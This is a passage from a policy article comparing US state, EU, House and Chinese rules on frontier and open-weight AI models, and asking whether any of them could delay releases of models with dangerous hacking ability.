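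New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still override some of these rules. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft would set up a federal system and temporarily displace certain state laws.

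These laws could miss many of the developers that matter most for the diffusion lag. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's R1. Newer Chinese models are much larger and may be closer to that threshold, but a company must also have over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties to apply.

The European Union has more power over access. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market and can fine it for refusing. These rules apply to Chinese and American companies that offer models in Europe. The law presumes systemic risk when training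 uses more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold would still miss R1, but the Commission can also designate models below it, a power that could be especially useful in biology.

A recall would work well for a hosted model, but the Commission could at most get an open-weight model's official download removed in Europe.

In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their concern that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are coming to depend on Chinese technology. The recommendations would restrict only honest users, because criminals can use the models without a federal contract. Better American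 open models could even shorten the diffusion lag.

China has the most direct authority over Z.ai and Moonshot. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, a form of access control. But those rules cover services offered to the public in China and don't stop a company from publishing weights for people abroad. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, points out that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. That may change, as 凤凰网 reported in November that China's economic planning agency would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

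| Rule | Access or disclosure | Could it delay a Chinese open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure, with a duty to follow one's own framework | Hardly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure | Hardly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure and independent audits | Hardly |
| EU AI Act | Both, for models posing systemic risk | In Europe, but it can't recall copies |
| House report | Neither; it recommends limits on use | No |
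| Chinese chatbot rules | Access to public services in China | Not for weights released abroad |
| Planned Chinese safety standards | Not yet clear | Possibly, if they cover publication |

A rule can postpone unrestricted access only if it binds the first developer willing to publish the weights, and in 2026 that developer was usually Chinese. Even without agreeing on AI policy generally, the American and Chinese governments could agree to test open-weight models before publication and delay any that exceeded a certain level of hacking ability. China would have a reason to agree, because criminals can use the same weights against Chinese hospitals and banks.

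American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, before its weights came out. This small precedent suggests that testing across borders is feasible when a developer cooperates. Agreeing on what happens after a bad result would be harder, because delaying the release would lose the developer business and competitors in a third country could publish first.
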